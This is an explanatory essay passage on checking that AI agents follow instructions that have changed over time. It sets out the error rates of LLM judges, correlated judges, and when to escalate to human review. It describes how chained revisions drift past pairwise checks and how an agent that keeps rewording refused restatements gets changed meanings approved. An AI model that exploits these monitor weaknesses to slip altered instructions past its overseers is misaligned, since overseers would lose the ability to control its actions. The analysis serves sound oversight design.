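Sometimes the approved text itself changes. On Monday, a company might ask an agent to archive records over seven years old. On Tuesday it might raise the limit to ten years, and on Wednesday drop the requirement to tell the data office. If the agent archives an eight-year-old record on Thursday, it is following an instruction that no longer applies.

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by turning ordinary tasks into conversations in which the user adds, replaces and withdraws requirements. When eight models received the final task directly, they completely solved 58 to 64 percent of cases. When they had to work it out from the conversations with the most changes, they completely solved 18 to 26 percent.

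Length explains little of this. In a separate comparison, the average score was 0.778 for tasks given in a single message, 0.734 for conversations without changes, and 0.469 for equally long conversations with changes.

Summarizing the conversation did not reliably help. One model scored 0.367 with the full conversation, and 0.354 and 0.392 with two systems that compress it. A summary can contain both "seven years" and "ten years" without showing which one applies, so the agent has to choose. Keeping a list of the requirements still in force raised the score to 0.467, and supplying the correct final list raised it to 0.549. Even with the correct list, the old requirements were still in the conversation and may have influenced the result.

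A judge who compares the agent's work only with Monday's instruction would reject the ten-year limit, although the company asked for it. The right standard is the original text plus every change the person in charge has approved, in order, as in engineering change control. Wang and colleagues' extractor only adds to its list, so it could keep both limits. Such a list needs a way for the person in charge, and no one else, to retire an entry.

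### Small changes over a chain

The original remains the standard until someone approves a change, however many versions follow. But a judge may naturally compare each version with the one before it, because those two look most alike. For example, a judge might test each new version of the archiving instruction on five difficult cases and accept it if no more than one result differs from the previous version's.

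| Version | Wording | Newly changed case | Changes from the previous version | Changes from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Archive customer records older than seven years unless they are under legal hold, and tell the data office before deleting anything. | | | |
| 1 | Archive customer records **at least seven years old** unless they are under legal hold, and tell the data office before deleting anything. | A record exactly seven years old goes into the archive | 1 | 1 |
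| 2 | Archive customer records at least seven years old unless **a court has put them on hold**, and tell the data office before deleting anything. | So does a record that the company's lawyers have frozen | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | Archive customer records at least seven years old unless a court has put them on hold, and tell the data office **when** deleting anything. | The data office can no longer object in time | 1 | 3 |
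| 4 | Archive **and clear out** customer records at least seven years old unless a court has put them on hold, and tell the data office when deleting anything. | The agent deletes the original of a nine-year-old record | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | **Clear out** customer records at least seven years old unless a court has put them on hold, and tell the data office when deleting anything. | No archive copy of that record remains | 1 | 5 |

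The judge accepts all five versions. By the last one, the agent permanently deletes records that the company's lawyers have frozen, and the data office finds out too late. A judge who compared each version with the original, using the same tolerance, would have stopped at version 2.

If each version can differ from the last in up to k cases, the version after n steps can differ from the original in up to n × k cases. Exact equivalence avoids this because k is zero. Morgan pointed out that refinement avoids it too.

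Even a judge with a strict standard makes mistakes, and these also add up. Suppose 5 percent of new versions introduce a change and the judge misses 40 percent of them, as air traffic controllers did with wrong readbacks in the 1996 study. An unnoticed change then enters at 2 percent of steps, so the chance of at least one is about 10 percent after five steps and 33 percent after twenty. Both texts in the next comparison contain the missed change, so later pairwise checks cannot find it. Similarly, lawyers who read only the code of 1874 could not tell that a clause was missing from Section 1983. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, make a similar point about AI systems, where information can disappear between stages while every component reports success.

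Comparing each version with the original gives the judge another chance to catch a change at every step, though a judge who has missed a change once may well miss it again. Kaliutau's tests suggest that the comparison also gets harder as the wording moves further from the original, so it helps to check the original conditions one at a time. Comparing each version with the previous one is still useful for finding the step that introduced a change.

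## How far can a verdict of "same meaning" be trusted?

Someone who relies on a judge's approval needs to know what share of the restatements it accepts have changed in meaning. That share depends partly on the judge's false approval rate and partly on how common such changes were among the restatements it was given.

### From error rates to a chance of being wrong

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 restatements, and the judge wrongly approves 23 percent of those that change the meaning, as GLM did with the rewritten passages in Kaliutau's test. Suppose it also wrongly rejects 3 percent of the faithful ones. The 3 percent is an assumption, because that test contained no faithful rewrites.

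| | If 5% have changed | If 30% have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed restatements | 50 | 300 |
| Changed and approved | 11.5 | 69 |
| Faithful and approved | 921.5 | 679 |
| **Share of approved texts that have changed** | **1.2%** | **9.2%** |
| Share of rejected texts that have changed | 57% | 92% |

The calculation is an instance of Bayes' rule. With e for the share of restatements that have changed, and m and f for the false approval and false rejection rates as before, the share of approved texts that have changed is

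em / (em + (1 − e)(1 − f)).

An approval multiplies the odds that the meaning has changed by m / (1 − f). Here that is 0.24, so an approval cuts the odds to about a quarter of what they were. Odds of 5 to 95 become about 1.2 to 95, and odds of 30 to 70 become about 7 to 70. To bring the chance of a change after approval from 9.2 percent back to 1.2 percent, the company would need a judge that misses less than 3 percent of changes. Switching to a more careless agent can therefore make approvals less reliable by as much as switching to a judge that misses eight times as many changes.

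The company can't observe e directly, but it can estimate it from the share of restatements that the judge rejects, r:

e = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this kind of correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. In the first case above, the judge rejects 6.7 percent of the restatements, and the formula recovers the 5 percent that had changed. But the result is sensitive to f, the false rejection rate. If f were actually 1 percent, the same rejections would imply that 7.5 percent had changed, and if it were 5 percent, only 2.4 percent.

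The correction is useless when a check never rejects anything. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in 100 conversations, but the agent's automatic quality gate flagged none of those conversations. In a set of 220 conversations, the model judge behind the gate recorded a suspected bug in 125. Nobody had connected the judge's notes to the gate, which reacted only to crashes and a few fixed tests.

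With human judges, m can also change with e. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a visual search experiment in which people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only 1 percent did. If reading restatements works the same way, this is another reason to keep planted changes rare when testing people. A model that judges each restatement in a fresh conversation has no earlier cases to build expectations from, so it should not have this problem.

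### Measuring a judge with planted changes

An evaluator can measure m by planting known changes in faithful restatements, as mutation analysis does with code, and f by using restatements that are reworded just as much but keep the same meaning. People should check both sets. In the safety test by Dev and colleagues, human reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 records with planted violations before using them.

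A judge can catch every planted change in a short test and still miss some changes in later use. If its false approval rate, the share of changes it misses, is m, it will catch all of n planted changes with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for m gives a 95 percent upper confidence limit of about 3/n. After 80 trials without a miss, the false approval rate could still be nearly 4 percent. Lowering the limit to 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a miss.

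The limit is also an average over the kinds of change the tester planted. If the 80 trials cover seven kinds, from dropped exceptions to added authority, each kind gets about 11 trials, and the judge could still miss 24 percent of the changes of any one kind.

Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models to judge whether descriptions of computer circuits met their specifications. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs, which other language models had made while writing the code, but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug usually changes one visible symbol, while a real one sits in code that its author wrote to look right. An agent's misreading of an instruction may be similarly hard to see, because the rest of the restatement will fit it.

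The labels also need checking. Six of the "buggy" designs in the original set worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. These six accounted for half of the bugs that the models had apparently missed. A judge can also reject a changed text for the wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B called 74 percent of the faulty designs buggy but identified the actual fault in only 41 percent, so a tester who counts only verdicts will overrate a judge like this. The model also rejected 41 percent of the correct designs.

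The source of the test material matters in other fields too. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models grade mathematics solutions written by high-school students and by language models imitating students. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were off by two points or more on 28.7 percent of the real solutions and 12.8 percent of the imitations. Agents' restatements are written by models, so the same gap may not appear, but this result is a reason to build the test from restatements that the company's own agent has produced.

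Even then, planted changes only show how well the judge detects changes. To estimate how many approved restatements have changed in meaning, a company can have people carefully compare a random sample of them with the originals. If they find no changes in 300 restatements, then at most about 1 percent of all approved restatements have changed, again with 95 percent confidence. This method doesn't require estimates of e, m or f, but it assumes that the people miss nothing.

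### What a second judge adds

Suppose a restatement has to pass two judges, each of whom misses 23 percent of changes. If their errors are independent, about 5 percent of changes (0.23 × 0.23) will get past both. But false rejections will rise from 3 to about 6 percent.

As with the judges of Lean statements, language models' errors tend to overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. But a judge of restatements has only two possible verdicts, so two judges who are both wrong about a text always agree. The relevant measure for them is how often they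 are wrong about the same text.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact formula. If the judges' false approval rates are m₁ and m₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors on changed texts, the chance that both approve a changed text is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

For two judges that each have a 23 percent error rate, this is 0.053 + 0.177ρ. The table shows the results for three measured correlations. The last column assumes that 5 percent of restatements have changed the meaning and that false rejections are correlated to the same degree.

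| Correlation between errors | Where the figure comes from | Changes that both judges miss | Share of approved texts that have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent judges | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.25 | 15 open models judging true and false claims (Gorbett and colleagues) | 9.7% | 0.5% |
| 0.39 | Nine models judging whether one sentence follows from another (Kohli) | 12.2% | 0.7% |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choosing the better of two answers (Hossain and colleagues) | 15.2% | 0.8% |
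| 1 | Judges who always err together | 23% | 1.2% |

The third figure is from Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, and the fourth is from Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), *Agreement Overstates Evidence*. Both figures cover all the judges' errors, not only false approvals. None of the three studies tested restatements. Kohli's task, judging whether one text follows from another, is the closest, because two texts mean the same only if each follows from the other.

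Adding more judges to a panel soon stops helping. A panel of k judges is usually counted as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, where ρ is the correlation between judges. Kohli's nine models count as 2.2 votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas equally good independent judges would have been right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Some of these errors may be defensible, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagree about. Asking one model several times doesn't help either. When Mahmud took the majority of five answers from the same model, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly, because the model usually gave the same verdict all five times.

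The evidence that choosing models from different companies helps is weak. Gorbett and colleagues also extracted verdicts from the models' internal activity, using two methods. With one, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 but lowered the share of false claims that both accepted only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With the other, that share rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues found about the same correlation between leading models from different providers as between models from the same one. They found a correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one.

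A weaker second judge can therefore be the better choice if it tends to miss different changes from the first. Suppose the first judge misses 23 percent of changes and the second misses 40 percent, but their errors have a correlation of only 0.07. Both would miss the same change in 10.6 percent of cases. If the second judge also missed only 23 percent but the correlation was 0.56, both would miss 15.2 percent. The weaker judge may also reject many faithful restatements, so a company would have to measure the pair on both kinds of error before choosing it.

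### When refused restatements come back

The discussion so far assumes that each restatement is judged once, but in practice an agent often rewords a refused restatement and submits it again. If a restatement that changes the meaning has a 5 percent chance of passing each time, its chance of passing at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent.

That calculation treats the tries as independent. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, points out that a judge that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. In one set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers got past at least six of eight model judges. At the extreme, 5 percent of changed restatements might pass every time and the rest never, so ten tries would be no more likely to succeed than one. If the average chance stays at 5 percent per try, the true chance of passing at least once in ten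 tries lies between 5 and 40 percent. Rewording the restatement for each try probably brings that chance closer to 40 percent than resubmitting the same text would, because the judge gets new wording each time.

Resubmission also makes later approvals less trustworthy. The table shows results for the original judge on the same 1,000 restatements, 5 percent of which have changed in meaning. These results assume that the agent rewords every refused text without correcting any change in meaning, and that the tries are independent.

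| Try | Changed texts submitted | Faithful texts submitted | Changed texts approved | Faithful texts approved | Share of approved texts that have changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 950 | 11.5 | 921.5 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 38.5 | 28.5 | 8.9 | 27.6 | 24% |
| 3 | 29.6 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 0.8 | 89% |

Most faithful restatements pass on the first try, so those submitted again are mostly ones that changed the meaning. An approval on the third try is therefore very probably wrong, even though the judge is as good as before. Whoever receives an approved restatement should also see how many versions the judge refused.

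Assuming that rewording never removes the change is too pessimistic if the judge explains its refusals. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, had one model answer questions about financial reports and revise its answers after criticism from another. The share of correct answers rose from 53.6 percent in the first round to 78.3 percent in the second, but only to 88.7 percent by the tenth. They prove that allowing more rounds never reduces the number of answers that pass, but can raise or lower the share of passing answers that are wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that when wrong answers are penalized, the best number of attempts at a programming task is often below ten, even if attempts are free.

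To address this, Cho and Sun limit the number of rounds and send whatever is left to a person. Experts first grade a sample of the answers that passed, and a statistical test uses their grades to choose the limit and the passing score. With a tolerance of 5 percent, the models eventually handled 24 percent of the financial questions alone, and about 1.2 percent of the released answers were wrong.

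### When to ask a person

Let p be the chance that a restatement judged "same meaning" has in fact changed the meaning, H the harm if the agent acts on a changed one, and c the cost of having a person review it. A simple rule is to ask for a review when p × H exceeds c. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves that a rule of this form minimizes the expected loss, provided that the estimate of p is accurate and the review correctly determines whether the meaning changed.

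The table tests the rule on two actions, with invented costs.

| | Rename the archived files | Permanently delete the original records |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the meaning has changed | $20 to rename them again | $50,000 |
| Expected harm if p is 1.2% | $0.25 | $616 |
| Expected harm if p is 9.2% | $1.84 | $4,612 |
| Cost of review | $10 | $10 |
| Decision | Go ahead | Review |

The decision is the same in both cases even if the agent is much more careless than expected, so a rough estimate of p is good enough. Getting H right matters more, and it should include everything the agent will do under the restatement, so a $20 mistake repeated for 10,000 customers counts as $200,000.

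Reviewers also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore subtracts the chance that an error remains after review, and credits the review only with the harm it would prevent. If the reviewer misses 40 percent of changes, as controllers did with wrong readbacks in 1996, reviewing the deletion prevents $370 of expected harm instead of $616, which is still far more than $10.

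The rule also shows how good a judge would have to be before the company could skip the review. A judge that missed no changes in 80 trials might still miss nearly 4 percent of changes. If 5 percent of restatements changed the meaning, p could then be 0.2 percent, and the review would still prevent about $60 of expected harm. To get that figure below $10, the company would need a judge with no misses in nearly 500 trials, using changes as hard to spot as the real ones.

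The estimate of p should come from tests like these, not from the agent's own confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju asked eight models to decide questions such as whether a loan application would be approved, then either act on their answer or pass the case to a person. The models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of the conditions tested. Their thresholds for acting also varied widely. GPT-5-mini tended to act if its chance of being right was above about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano held back until it reached about 91 percent. Telling the models how serious a mistake would be helped most when they also reasoned at length before deciding.

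Some harms, such as a death, are hard to put a price on, and a company may prefer to require a review every time one is possible. But it can't require a review for everything. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers as becoming less reliable as they receive more cases, so each unnecessary review makes the necessary ones a little less reliable. A company that sends every file renaming and deletion to a reviewer may therefore have less protection against a wrongful deletion than one that sends only the deletions.
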